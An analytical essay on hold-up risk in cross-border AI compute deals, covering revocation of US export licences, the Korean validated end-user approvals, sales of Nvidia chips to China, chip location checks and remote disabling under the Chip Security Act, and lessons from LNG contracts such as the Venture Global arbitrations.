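The theory fits security imperfectly because much of the damage from a leak would fall on the exporting state, whoever owned the chips. An American cloud firm has some reason to care about that damage, since it faces American penalties and could lose licences for its sites elsewhere. A host-owned company with a single campus has less to lose. Changing a company's nationality, as G42 has promised to do, would help only if it brought the company's assets and managers within reach of American law.

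The parties can also own different assets. A cloud firm could own the chips, which it can move, while the host owns the site. Under Hart and Moore's theory, a single party should own assets that are useless apart, such as a data hall and the cooling plant built for it.

### Sakhalin-2

The Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project in Russia's far east shows that ownership protects an investor much less when the other party is a government. In 2006 Shell owned 55% of the project, and the Japanese companies Mitsui and Mitsubishi owned the rest. Under a 1994 agreement, the Russian state would receive only a small royalty until the investors had recovered their costs, so its main returns came late, as in Thomas and Worrall's model. In 2005 Shell doubled its cost estimate to about $20 billion, which delayed those returns further just as high oil prices made the project more valuable.

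In September 2006, when most of the construction was finished, Russia withdrew an environmental approval. By December the owners had agreed to sell half of the project plus one share to the state-controlled company Gazprom for $7.45 billion, and the environmental dispute soon eased. The timing looks like hold-up, because the owners had sunk most of their money and had not yet exported any liquefied gas. But the project had damaged the environment, and the higher costs hurt Russia. The owners lost control, though they received a substantial payment and kept a share of the profits. Gazprom still needed Shell's skills because it had little experience with liquefied gas.

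After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Shell announced that it would leave the Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project. In June a presidential decree transferred the project to a new Russian company and gave the foreign shareholders a month to apply for equivalent stakes. Mitsui and Mitsubishi applied, with the Japanese government's support, and kept their 12.5% and 10% stakes. Shell did not apply, and its 27.5% stake eventually went to Gazprom. All three had held shares in the same project, so legal title alone doesn't explain the difference. The Japanese companies were willing to stay, and Japan was still buying the gas.

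The safety of a cloud firm's stake in a Gulf campus would likewise depend on what the firm could still offer the host. Gazprom needed Shell's skills less once the plant was running, but a host that seized a campus would soon need new chips from the firm's home country.

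## Writing the right to revoke a licence

A host's need for more chips restrains it only if the exporting state can refuse to send them. The revocation right is that state's power to suspend, withdraw or let lapse a licence it has already granted. It deters the host from smuggling chips or renting them to forbidden users. But a host that has kept every promise would also lose heavily if its licences ended, so the exporting state can use the right to demand new concessions worth up to the full amount the host has at risk.

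In the earlier example, the host stood to lose 7 if licences stopped, while the exporting state would lose only 4 in future benefits by breaking the agreement. The exporting state therefore has reason to keep the agreement only if the right to revoke lets it demand no more than 4. The table shows how each limit, applied alone, would change the largest possible demand.

| Form of the right | Assumption | Largest demand |
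|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | 7 |
| Stated causes only | An independent panel rejects a false accusation half the time | 3.5 |
| Two years' notice | The host recovers 1 of its 7 in each year of notice | 5 |
| Time to cure | The alleged fault costs 1 to fix | 1 |
| Installed chips protected | Half of the site already has its chips | 3.5 |
| Compensation of 3 if there was no breach | The exporting state actually pays | 4 |

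A list of causes for revocation helps only if someone other than the exporting state decides whether a cause exists. The causes should also be easy to check, such as chips missing from an inventory or an unapproved customer. Listing "national security" as a cause would restore the unlimited right to revoke. But no list can cover every future misuse, so an exporting state will want some freedom to act outside it. One compromise is to let that state revoke a licence for any reason, but require it to pay compensation unless the cause is listed.

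A notice period also gives a dishonest host more time. On the earlier figures, a host that cheats loses 13.5 in future benefits. Two years' notice would let it collect about 2.6 of that, reducing its loss to 10.9. This is still more than the 8 it gains from breach, but the host might keep misusing chips during the notice period. It is safer to let the exporting state suspend deliveries immediately when it has evidence of smuggling, and to require notice when it is only changing its policy.

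A right to cure works well for a broken camera or a late report, because the host would rather pay for the repair than make a larger concession. It does little about smuggled chips, which the host can hardly recover. If the right covered every breach, a host could cheat until an inspector caught it and then use the right to keep its licence. The exporting state could also evade this limit on revocation by alleging a fault that nobody can fix.

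The exporting state loses little deterrence by protecting installed chips from revocation, because it usually has no way to take them back. The protection has to include repairs, spare parts and software updates, and it becomes less useful as the chips age and the host needs new ones.

Compensation of 7 would remove all of the exporting state's leverage. But a host guaranteed full compensation would build as freely on a site likely to lose its licence as on a safe one. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro identified this problem in 1984 for land that a government may take. An exporting state facing a large bill might also tolerate a real danger rather than revoke the licence, or invent a breach to avoid paying.

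### What American law provides

American law contains almost none of these limits. Section 750.8 of the Export Administration Regulations, in the part titled *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, makes every export licence issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". BIS can also stop a shipment at any stage and order one already on its way to return or unload.

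An older version of the rule, BIS's *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, allowed revocation without notice when someone had violated the regulations or was about to. BIS removed this condition in March 2011. According to BIS's *Export Administration Regulations*, the change made clear that the United States could also stop licensed exports in which it "may subsequently have an interest, including a foreign policy interest".

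A buyer that needs no licence is not much safer. Under eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain goods without applying. BIS can also change the rules themselves quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duties to publish a proposal, take public comments and wait before a rule takes effect. A rule like the one that freed the UAE from licensing in July 2026 could therefore be repealed with immediate effect.

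The exporting state can also let a licence lapse or delay the next one. Licences generally last four years, so a host that expects ten years of deliveries would ordinarily need at least three. BIS grants longer terms for multi-year projects, so a host should ask its supplier to request one. BIS must decide an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. But it may pause this period while it negotiates conditions or waits for assurances from the host government, so a decision can take much longer.

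A company whose licence is revoked has few remedies. When BIS intends to deny an application, it must give its legal basis and, where security allows, its reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial. Section 750.8 sets out no such steps for a revocation. The company can ask a senior Commerce Department official to reconsider, but the licence normally stays revoked during the review. The 2018 act also excludes these decisions from the general statute under which American courts review agency actions. The company can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, though judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

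Compensation is unlikely too. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court refused to compensate an importer after the government revoked its permits to import rifles, because the company had knowingly entered a business that the government controlled. The host's position is even weaker, because the exporter normally holds the licence. The host may have to rely on Nvidia or a cloud firm to object, and either might prefer to stay on good terms with BIS.

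A licensing official can hardly sign away a power that the regulations reserve, so the limits in the table need support from outside the licence. The host can arrange for its own investments to stop automatically if deliveries stop. An escrow agent can hold the compensation, or the chipmaker can guarantee it.

The US government could also promise to pay compensation if it revokes a licence, rather than promise never to revoke one. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them. A similar promise in a chip agreement would probably require Congress to authorise the money, and American courts may lack jurisdiction over a deal between two governments.

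### Standing approvals and the Korean plants

A foreign data centre can avoid separate licences for each shipment if BIS approves it in advance as a "validated end-user". The scheme began in October 2024 and excludes sites in China and other countries under American arms embargoes (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*).

The operator gives BIS a list of its current and potential customers, its security plans and an account of its dealings with blacklisted companies. The host government must assure the US government that the technology will be safe. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then decide whether to approve the site. If they do, BIS sends a letter that lists what suppliers may ship and on what conditions. The conditions can include inspections by American officials and a cap on the computing power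 sold to countries of concern. Every six months the operator reports its inventory, its customers and how they use the chips.

For the host, one thorough review replaces a series of licences, each of which would have given officials a chance to ask for more. The exporting state gains information and a stronger deterrent, because an operator that cheats could lose its access to all future chips at once. But the operator builds its whole business around an approval that BIS can withdraw.

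Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory-chip makers, held standing approvals under the older part of the scheme. Both have plants in China that depend on American manufacturing equipment, and from October 2023 suppliers could ship that equipment without individual licences. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the approvals at the end of the year. It did not accuse either company of a violation, but argued that the approvals gave foreign firms an advantage over American ones. BIS said it would grant licences for the plants to keep operating but not to expand or upgrade. In December the United States approved the supply of equipment for 2026.

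Four months' notice was generous by the standard of section 750.8, but short for factories that cost billions of dollars and last for decades. The promise to keep the plants running resembled protection for installed chips. It preserved much of the value of what the companies had built, but took away their room to grow. Yearly renewal was the bigger change. A plant with ten years of useful life left used to have an approval with no end date. It now needs ten yearly approvals, and its owner has already sunk the investment before each one.

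South Korea was negotiating the terms of a $350 billion investment pledge to the United States when BIS made its announcement. BIS did not link the two, so this is not a proven case of hold-up, but a yearly licence would make hold-up easy.

### Selling chips to China

Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, is a clearer example. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence to export it there, which left Nvidia with stock it could not sell in China without one. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licences. For the H20s Nvidia had already made, this was close to hold-up, because few other customers wanted them and Nvidia would have been better off accepting a much larger cut than leaving them unsold. For chips it had not yet made, the 15% was more like a toll, since Nvidia could decline to produce any more.

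Critics argued that the payments violated the Constitution's ban on export taxes and the 2018 act's ban on licence fees. But the companies that paid wanted the licences, so they had little reason to sue.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review and set the other conditions. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need. Exports of a chip to China, measured by computing performance, may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The rule doesn't mention the 25%, which the administration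 arranged to collect as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

The certification about American supply should worry buyers elsewhere, even though it applies only to China and Macau. If a Gulf agreement contained a similar condition, a rise in American demand could halt deliveries to a host that had done nothing wrong, just when chips were scarcest. A host could ask for a guaranteed minimum quantity, or for the right to delay its own investment until deliveries resumed.

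A licence doesn't ensure delivery either. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records carry the label "Approved, not shipped". Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026. A host that pays when BIS grants a licence could therefore pay for chips that never arrive.

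Buyers cannot count on confidentiality either. Brian Mast, a committee chairman, used a power under the 2018 act to make the licensing records public, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). A host that hands over its customers' names should assume that Congress could publish them.

### AI models and installed chips

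Export controls can interrupt a service even if the chips keep running. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A ministry that had built its services on those models would have had to find a substitute at once, and a clause that protects only hardware would not have helped. A host that relies on American models or cloud accounts should therefore negotiate notice for those as well.

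BIS has given some protection to installed chips. On 31 May 2026 it reminded exporters that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever their data centres are. But "until further notice", BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does not require bona fide data-centre operators that otherwise follow the regulations to stop using or servicing their chips.

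In the example, protecting installed chips cut the largest demand from 7 to 3.5. Protection that BIS can end at any time achieves much less, because the exporting state can threaten to end it. A lender would also hesitate to finance a site with only that protection. Protection for a fixed term, such as five years from installation, would let the host plan with more certainty. The exporting state would give up little, since most of the chips' strategic value would be gone by then.

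A deadline at least gives operators time to adjust. In November 2026, BIS tightened its rules on data centres with Chinese customers but gave sites already over the new limit until 17 February 2027, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

### Location checks and remote disabling

Revoking a licence mainly stops chips that have not yet shipped. Location checks and remote disabling would extend the exporting state's leverage to chips already delivered.

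One kind of location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This makes smuggling easier to detect, and the earlier test for imperfect inspections shows roughly how much that matters. The table uses the same host, with a yearly benefit of 1.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and a breach gain of 8.

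| Monitoring | Breaches caught | False alarms each year | Largest breach gain it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional inspections | 50% | 2% | 5.5 |
| Inspections and location checks | 90% | 2% | 10.1 |
| The same, with more false alarms | 90% | 6% | 7.4 |

Better detection makes the agreement hold, but a rise in false alarms from 2% to 6% undoes the improvement. A chip can miss a signal because of a network fault or a power cut, so one missed check should lead to inspecting the chip rather than revoking the licence.

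The best current methods locate a chip to within about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen, but not one warehouse from another in the same city. Location data also can't show whether a Chinese customer is using the chips over a network. A host that receives the same data can use it to disprove a false accusation. But the exporting state also learns where the host keeps its chips, and can punish a move that the host considers its own business.

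Remote disabling changes the bargain much more. Suppose the host owns working chips worth 10 to it, in addition to the 7 it has exposed in the site. If the exporting state could switch off the chips, the host would have 17 at risk. It would lose 23.5 instead of 13.5 if it cheated, but it could also face a demand more than twice as large as before even if it behaved well.

The extra deterrence is useless if the host would gain only 8 from a breach, because it already had more than that to lose. If misuse became worth 16, the threat to withhold future chips would no longer be enough, and a power to disable would save the agreement. The exporting state would also need a stronger reason not to abuse that power, since it would still lose only 4 by doing so.

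In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, planned a bill that would stop chips from starting up unless they were licensed, according to Reuters. If such a licence had to be renewed regularly, a chip buyer would be almost as exposed to a cutoff as a gas buyer.

Buyers would pay less for chips on those terms. If a host thought it had a 5% chance of losing the chips each year, the expected value of five years' use would fall by about 14%. A Chinese supplier whose chips were a little worse or more expensive might then become attractive, and the exporting state would lose some of the influence it had hoped to gain.

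A narrower trigger would reduce this fear. The chips could be set to stop working automatically only if they left an approved site, so the host would control whether that happened. Disabling them for any other reason could require the consent of both governments or of an independent body. Neither measure would remove the risk that a hacker finds and uses the switch.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would write location checks into American law. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The draft would allow these checks to use data centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

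Supporters of the bill want to stop chips from being smuggled to China and think the tracking technology is ready. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and notes that chips already report data such as temperature and power use. It adds that the bill does not require a particular technology. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

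Nvidia has moved closer to the supporters of location checks. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement the measures. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced, without giving a start date, that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free tracking software. Nvidia has opposed remote disabling much more firmly. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology.

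Foreign buyers differ in how they respond to security controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, and Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing also wants to promote Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only motive. Humain, by contrast, received its first approval in 2025 on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. A Gulf company that needs a steady supply may welcome checks that make approvals faster, but it may not accept a shutdown function that Washington controls.

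CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* examined a version of the bill that did not require a kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. That version also postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study. A host should still define due process in its own agreement, including who hears the case and whether the chips keep running in the meantime.

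As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that this was the last approval the three bills needed before joining the package. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences, so a buyer who needed one of those licences would have to satisfy Congress as well as BIS.

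## Setting price, quantity and renegotiation terms: evidence from LNG

Export licences lie outside the supply contract, but the parties can still agree on the price, the quantity and the start date. Buyers and sellers of liquefied natural gas (LNG) have written such terms for decades. LNG is natural gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. A liquefaction plant can cost more than $10 billion and has almost no other use, so its developer usually signs up customers before building it. Banks are then willing to lend because the customers have promised to pay.

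### How an LNG contract works

In 2018 Shell agreed to buy LNG from Calcasieu Pass, a plant that the American company Venture Global was building in Louisiana. Shell would take 1 million tonnes a year for 20 years (Rowlands, *Venture Global enters LNG SPA with Shell*). The price combines a charge tied to Henry Hub, the main American benchmark for natural gas, with a fee that rises with inflation. The charge covers the seller's fuel and the fee pays for the plant. Many other LNG contracts, especially in Asia, tie the price to oil.

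| Clause | How it usually works | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | The sale runs for about 20 years | The buyer demands a lower price once the plant exists |
| Take-or-pay | The buyer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes delivery | The buyer refuses cargoes to force the price down |
| Deliver-or-pay | The seller pays for cargoes it fails to deliver | The seller withholds cargoes to force the price up |
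| Price indexation | A formula adjusts the price automatically | Either side demands a new price whenever the market moves |
| Price review | At set intervals, either side can ask for a new formula, and arbitrators decide if they disagree | The formula drifts so far from the market that one side would rather leave |
| Destination limits | The buyer may unload only at named ports | The buyer resells cheap cargoes to the seller's other customers |

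Destination limits protect the seller's prices in other markets, but they leave the buyer more exposed to hold-up. A buyer that cannot resell unwanted cargoes has to pay for them and recovers nothing. Price reviews put the seller at risk, because they reopen the bargain after it has built the plant. The seller can reduce this risk by limiting how often reviews take place and what the arbitrators may change.

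*International Gas Contracts* (2022) describes a traditional division of risk in which the seller bears the risk that prices will fall and the buyer bears the risk that it will need less gas. Under Shell's formula, the buyer also bears the price risk, because it owes the fee even when LNG sells overseas for less than it costs to buy and ship. A lender to the plant therefore has little reason to worry about gas prices, as long as the buyer can pay.

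### What studies of gas contracts found

Take-or-pay also affects when a buyer refuses gas. In 1985 the economists Scott Masten and Keith Crocker argued that the payment for refusing should equal the seller's loss. Suppose the contract price is 10 and the seller could get 7 elsewhere. The seller loses 3 if the buyer refuses, so the buyer should owe 3, or 30% of the price. The buyer will then refuse gas only when it values the gas at less than the 7 someone else would pay. If it owed 90% of the price, it would take gas worth as little as 1 to it.

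Masten and Crocker compared contracts between American gas producers and pipeline companies. The take-or-pay percentage was lower where more pipelines served a gas field, as the theory predicts, because a producer there could replace a buyer more easily. Federal price ceilings raised the percentage, because pipelines that could not offer a higher price competed by promising to take more gas. In a 1988 paper the same economists found that companies signed shorter contracts where regulation had distorted the take-or-pay terms, and also after the 1973 oil embargo made the future harder to predict. Chip buyers may repeat the pipelines' mistake in a shortage if they compete for supplies by promising to buy more than they will want later.

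In a 2008 study, Anne Neumann and Christian von Hirschhausen examined about 300 international gas contracts. Contracts tied to a specific new investment ran several years longer on average than others, and contracts became shorter as gas markets grew more competitive. Both findings fit the theory that long contracts protect sunk investment.

None of these studies shows how much less companies would have invested without the contracts. Companies choose contract terms and investments together, so a company that expects a lasting relationship may build a dedicated plant and sign a long contract for the same reason. The studies also cover only signed deals, and the worst hold-up problems may have prevented a deal altogether.

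*Long-term Contracts and Efficiency in the Liquefied Natural Gas (LNG) Industry* (Zahur, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate what would happen without long-term contracts. The data cover the world LNG market from 2004 to 2017, when such contracts governed about 70% of trade, according to *Long-term Contracts and Efficiency in the LNG Industry* (Jeon, 2026). Zahur infers each side's bargaining power from when companies signed contracts and when they invested. Without long-term contracts, sellers build less because they expect buyers to bargain hard once the plant exists.

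In an earlier version of the paper, Zahur estimated that without long-term contracts, investment would fall by 27% but cargoes would more often go to the buyers who valued them most. Buyers and sellers sign too many of these contracts because they ignore that each one leaves less gas for everyone else to trade. Removing only the rigidities in the contracts would reduce investment by 16% and raise welfare, the total gain to everyone in the market, by 9%. The newer version puts these figures at 30% and 21%.

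These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about bargaining, and they changed so much between versions that their direction is more reliable than their size. The data also end before the price shocks of 2022 and 2026, when both flexibility and guaranteed supply were worth more. Another reason to keep some form of long contract is that steadier income lets a plant's owner borrow more, as Hartley points out in *The Future of Long-term LNG Contracts*. Hartley also expects growing trade to make contracts more flexible about quantities and destinations.

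For compute, this favours combining a firm duty to pay with a right to resell. The resale right is harder to grant than in the gas trade, because the exporting state wants to know who uses the chips. Limiting resale to a list of users that the state has already approved would preserve most of the benefit.

### Venture Global's early cargoes

Venture Global's Calcasieu Pass plant began producing LNG in 2022, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine sharply raised prices. For more than three years, the company sold the plant's output on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price for single cargoes. Its long-term customers were left waiting for their contracted cargoes, and seven of them took the company to arbitration.

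The dispute was over the start date. Shell had asked for a fixed date during negotiations and Venture Global had refused, according to the New York Supreme Court in *Shell NA LNG LLC v Venture Global Calcasieu Pass, LLC* (2026). Deliveries to Shell would instead begin on the "Commercial Operation Date", which could not occur until the whole plant was finished, tested and able to supply everything Venture Global had promised, and Venture Global had notified Shell. Until then, Venture Global could sell the plant's LNG to anyone.

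A testing period like this has a legitimate purpose. A seller usually becomes liable for missed deliveries once commercial operations begin, so it wants to fix any faults before then, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). Venture Global blamed the delay on problems with its power supply and on the plant's unusual design. Calcasieu Pass has 18 small liquefaction units instead of the usual two or three, so it could start producing early but took longer to finish.

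The delay was profitable. Shell said that Venture Global earned more than $20 billion from over 400 spot cargoes before it declared the start of commercial operations in April 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). A consultancy hired by Shell estimated that 330 of those cargoes earned $3.5 billion more than they would have under the contracts.

| Customer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Shell | Venture Global won, August 2025 |
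| BP | BP won, October 2025 |
| Repsol | Venture Global won, January 2026 |
| Galp | Galp won, October 2026 |
| Unipec | Settled |
| Edison and Orlen | No win by mid-October 2026 |

The arbitrators in Shell's case decided unanimously for Venture Global. They relied partly on an independent engineer, who testified that declaring the start in October 2022, as Shell wanted, would have been premature. Argus Media reported that after this win, Venture Global's chief executive, Mike Sabel, expected to win the remaining cases because the contracts and facts were so alike.

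BP accused Venture Global of unfair behaviour, an argument Shell had not pressed, according to five people close to the case cited in Reuters' *How BP won its $1 billion-plus case against Venture Global* (2025). BP's arbitrators found that Venture Global had declared the start too late and had not acted as a "reasonable and prudent operator". Repsol's arbitrators applied the same standard to the same plant and found that Venture Global had met it, according to Bracewell (2026). The contracts may have differed in detail, and arbitrators do not have to follow one another's decisions.

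The losing parties could also expect little help from the courts. Shell asked a New York court to set aside the arbitration award against it, alleging that Venture Global had concealed evidence. The court refused in March 2026, noting that judges must uphold an award if the arbitrators offered "even a barely colorable justification".

A buyer that wins may not recover much either. Galp can recover at most $170 million and must wait for a damages hearing in 2027 or 2028, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Tribunal Says Venture Global Stiffed Galp on Calcasieu Pass LNG* (2026). The disputed contracts limit Venture Global's total liability to about $1.6 billion, according to Riviera's *Tribunal rules in favour of Venture Global*. If Shell's consultancy is right about the extra $3.5 billion, Venture Global would still have been $1.9 billion ahead if every customer had won the maximum. The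 four published awards have split evenly, and at those odds its expected liability would have been only $0.8 billion. BP is contesting the limit and seeks between $3.7 billion and more than $6 billion, according to TXF's *BP 'seeks at least $3.7bn from Venture Global arbitration'* (2026).

*Venture Global shares sink as bp's arbitration win renews worries* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that none of the customers in arbitration tried to end its contract. The contracts entitled them to LNG at well below the market price, so leaving would have hurt them and freed Venture Global to keep selling at the market price. A self-enforcing agreement relies on the threat to end the deal. The customers could have made that threat, but it is useless when a shortage makes the seller want to leave.

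Reputation did not restrain Venture Global much. Its shares had lost nearly 70% of their value by November 2025, ten months after its initial public offering. But Blum (2026) reports in *Venture Global plans to become the world’s largest gas exporter* that they rose 73% in 2026 before its November results, and that its long-term contracts are cheaper than its rivals'. Many buyers evidently thought a low price was worth the risk of a late start.

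Venture Global used a gap in the contract to postpone its obligations, and two panels found that it was entitled to do so. This was not strictly hold-up, because the company did not demand better terms from its customers. A cloud firm could do the same by describing a finished campus as "under test" while renting out the chips at shortage prices. Bracewell reports that LNG buyers now negotiate the testing period more closely. However, under a March 2026 agreement between two Venture Global companies, sales were still to begin at the "Commercial Operation Date" (Venture Global, 2026).

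To avoid the problem, a compute contract could set a final date after which deliveries are due, whether or not the seller has declared the site ready. It could treat the site as open once other customers have paid to use a stated share of it for, say, 60 days. It could also let the long-term customer buy any early output at the contract price. If an engineer must certify completion, the two sides should appoint the engineer jointly. In Shell's case, Venture Global had hired the engineer who testified.

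### LNG contracts in the 2026 war

The pattern repeated at Venture Global's second plant, Plaquemines, during the war with Iran. The war cut Qatar's exports, and Plaquemines shipped spot cargoes throughout. Venture Global finished testing the first phase on 31 October 2026, 22 months after the plant first produced LNG. Shell received the first long-term cargo the next day (Williams 2026, *Venture Global Begins Supplying Plaquemines Customers Under Long-Term LNG Contracts*).

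Spot prices were then about $34 per million British thermal units (a standard measure of heat) in Europe and $32 in Asia, far above the contract prices. If a cargo holds 3.5 million of these units, the contract price is $8 per unit and the spot price after shipping costs is $30, the seller earns $77 million more by selling it on the spot market. In August Venture Global had raised its profit forecast for the second consecutive quarter because it expected higher fees for its unsold cargoes, according to Reuters' *Venture Global lifts 2026 core profit forecast for second straight quarter* (2026). In the third quarter it made $2.55 billion, compared with $429 million a year earlier.

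Venture Global argued that bringing Plaquemines into service early had helped to supply Europe and Asia. This is fair, since the spot cargoes went to buyers who badly needed them. The company also began long-term deliveries while prices were near a 46-month high, so the spot price alone cannot explain its timing. Even so, the long-term customers went without cheap gas for most of the war.

LNG contracts usually contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. If war damages the seller's plant, the seller then owes neither gas nor compensation, and the customer has to buy on the spot market when prices are likely to be high.

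A customer of a Gulf data centre could ask for more than this, because computing work is easier to move than gas. An operator with sites in several countries could promise to supply equivalent capacity elsewhere if a war closed one of them. The contract should also state whether a refused export licence counts as force majeure. If a refusal counts, a tenant that cannot import its chips can stop paying rent, and the host bears the cost of the empty hall.

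### When the parties can rewrite the contract

In 1999 the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch showed that a contract's power to protect an investment from renegotiation depends on who benefits from the investment.

Suppose a host spends 1 on equipment that reduces its own costs by 2. If the contract fixes the price it receives, the host keeps the whole saving. But if the host spends the money on guarding the chips, most of the benefit goes to the exporting state. At a fixed price, the host earns the same whether it guards them well or badly, so it has no financial reason to spend the money.

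An option to buy at a fixed price can solve this if the parties cannot renegotiate. In Hoppe and Schmitz's game, the seller can spend 8 to raise a unit's value from 10 to 22. A buyer with an option at 15 would purchase only an improved unit, so the seller would invest and make a profit of 7. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it can offer almost nothing once the seller has spent the 8, and a seller who foresees this will not invest. Che and Hausch proved that if an investment mainly benefits the partner, and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, even the best contract may do no better than having none.

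| Contract | Should the seller invest, in theory? | Pairs of people in which the seller invested | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, new offers allowed | No | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no new offers | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |

Among the human volunteers, a fixed price did worse than no contract. It left the buyer no way to reward a seller who had invested, and some pairs never signed. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that even the replaceable option helped because its price of 15 served as a reference point for what each side felt entitled to.

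Yao and colleagues ran 288 games with the AI agents under each contract, in settings drawn from 32 kinds of business. Mentioning 15 as a common but non-binding price produced no investment. Telling the agents to maximise profit made no difference.

The agents might simply have remembered that options solve hold-up, so some games tested this by setting the option price below the value of an unimproved unit. The buyer would then use the option whether or not the seller invested, and investing would only add to the seller's costs. None of the 48 sellers in these games invested, which suggests that they were responding to the payoffs rather than repeating a remembered answer.

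The main experiment used only two AI models, and Yao and colleagues note that renegotiable contracts might work better in a lasting relationship. But governments replace their negotiators, and a new team may not share the old team's sense of what is fair. A company that lets AI agents negotiate its compute purchases has even less reason to rely on fairness.

Yao and colleagues advise setting the price of a binding option above both the cost of the investment and the value of the unimproved unit, but below the value of the improved one, which in this game means between 10 and 22. The equivalent in a chip agreement is a reward that the host earns only by passing a security audit. The audit must be hard enough that a careless host would fail, and the reward must exceed the cost of passing.

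The parties still have to prevent a second offer, which is hard because two parties who both want to change a contract generally can. One solution is to give a third party a veto. Suppose an escrow agent holds the reward until the auditor reports a pass, and the host has already pledged the money to its lenders. The exporting state would then need the lenders' consent to pay less, and the lenders would lose money by agreeing. But the same veto could block a change that everyone else needed, so it should cover only the reward.

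### Minimum purchases of compute

Compute providers already use take-or-pay. CoreWeave told investors in its March 2025 prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts, under which customers pay whether or not they use the computers. Its contracts usually last two to five years, and customers typically pay 15% to 25% of the total value in advance. LNG contracts run much longer because an LNG plant lasts for decades.

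The advance payment works as a hostage, because a customer that walks away forfeits the part not yet credited. Suppose a customer signs a five-year contract for 20 a year and prepays 20 of the 100, which the provider credits evenly over the five years. After one year, the customer still has 80 worth of service to come and owes 64 for it. If market rents have fallen by 30%, it could buy the same service elsewhere for 56 and save 8 by walking away. If they have fallen by only 10%, the same service would cost 72 elsewhere, so the customer would stay. In this example, a 20% prepayment keeps the customer from leaving until rents have fallen by 20%. If they fall further, the provider has to rely on the courts to enforce the contract.

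However, a court cannot make a customer pay money it does not have. When US demand for gas fell in the early 1980s, pipeline companies ended up owing producers billions of dollars for gas they had not taken. The producers settled most of these claims for a fraction of what they were owed. A host that builds for an AI developer takes a similar risk, and should treat the minimum payment as worth no more than the developer's credit or the guarantee behind it.

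Unused computing time cannot be sold later, whereas gas that a buyer refuses can stay in the ground until it is sold. A high take-or-pay percentage is therefore more reasonable for compute when demand is weak. In a shortage, a lower percentage is enough because the provider can rent the time to someone else. If a provider charges $2.00 per GPU-hour and could get $1.40 from another customer, it loses $0.60 for each hour the original customer does not use, so by Masten and Crocker's reasoning that customer should owe 30% of the price. The parties could get the same result without changing the percentage every month by requiring full payment and letting the customer rent its unused time to other approved users.

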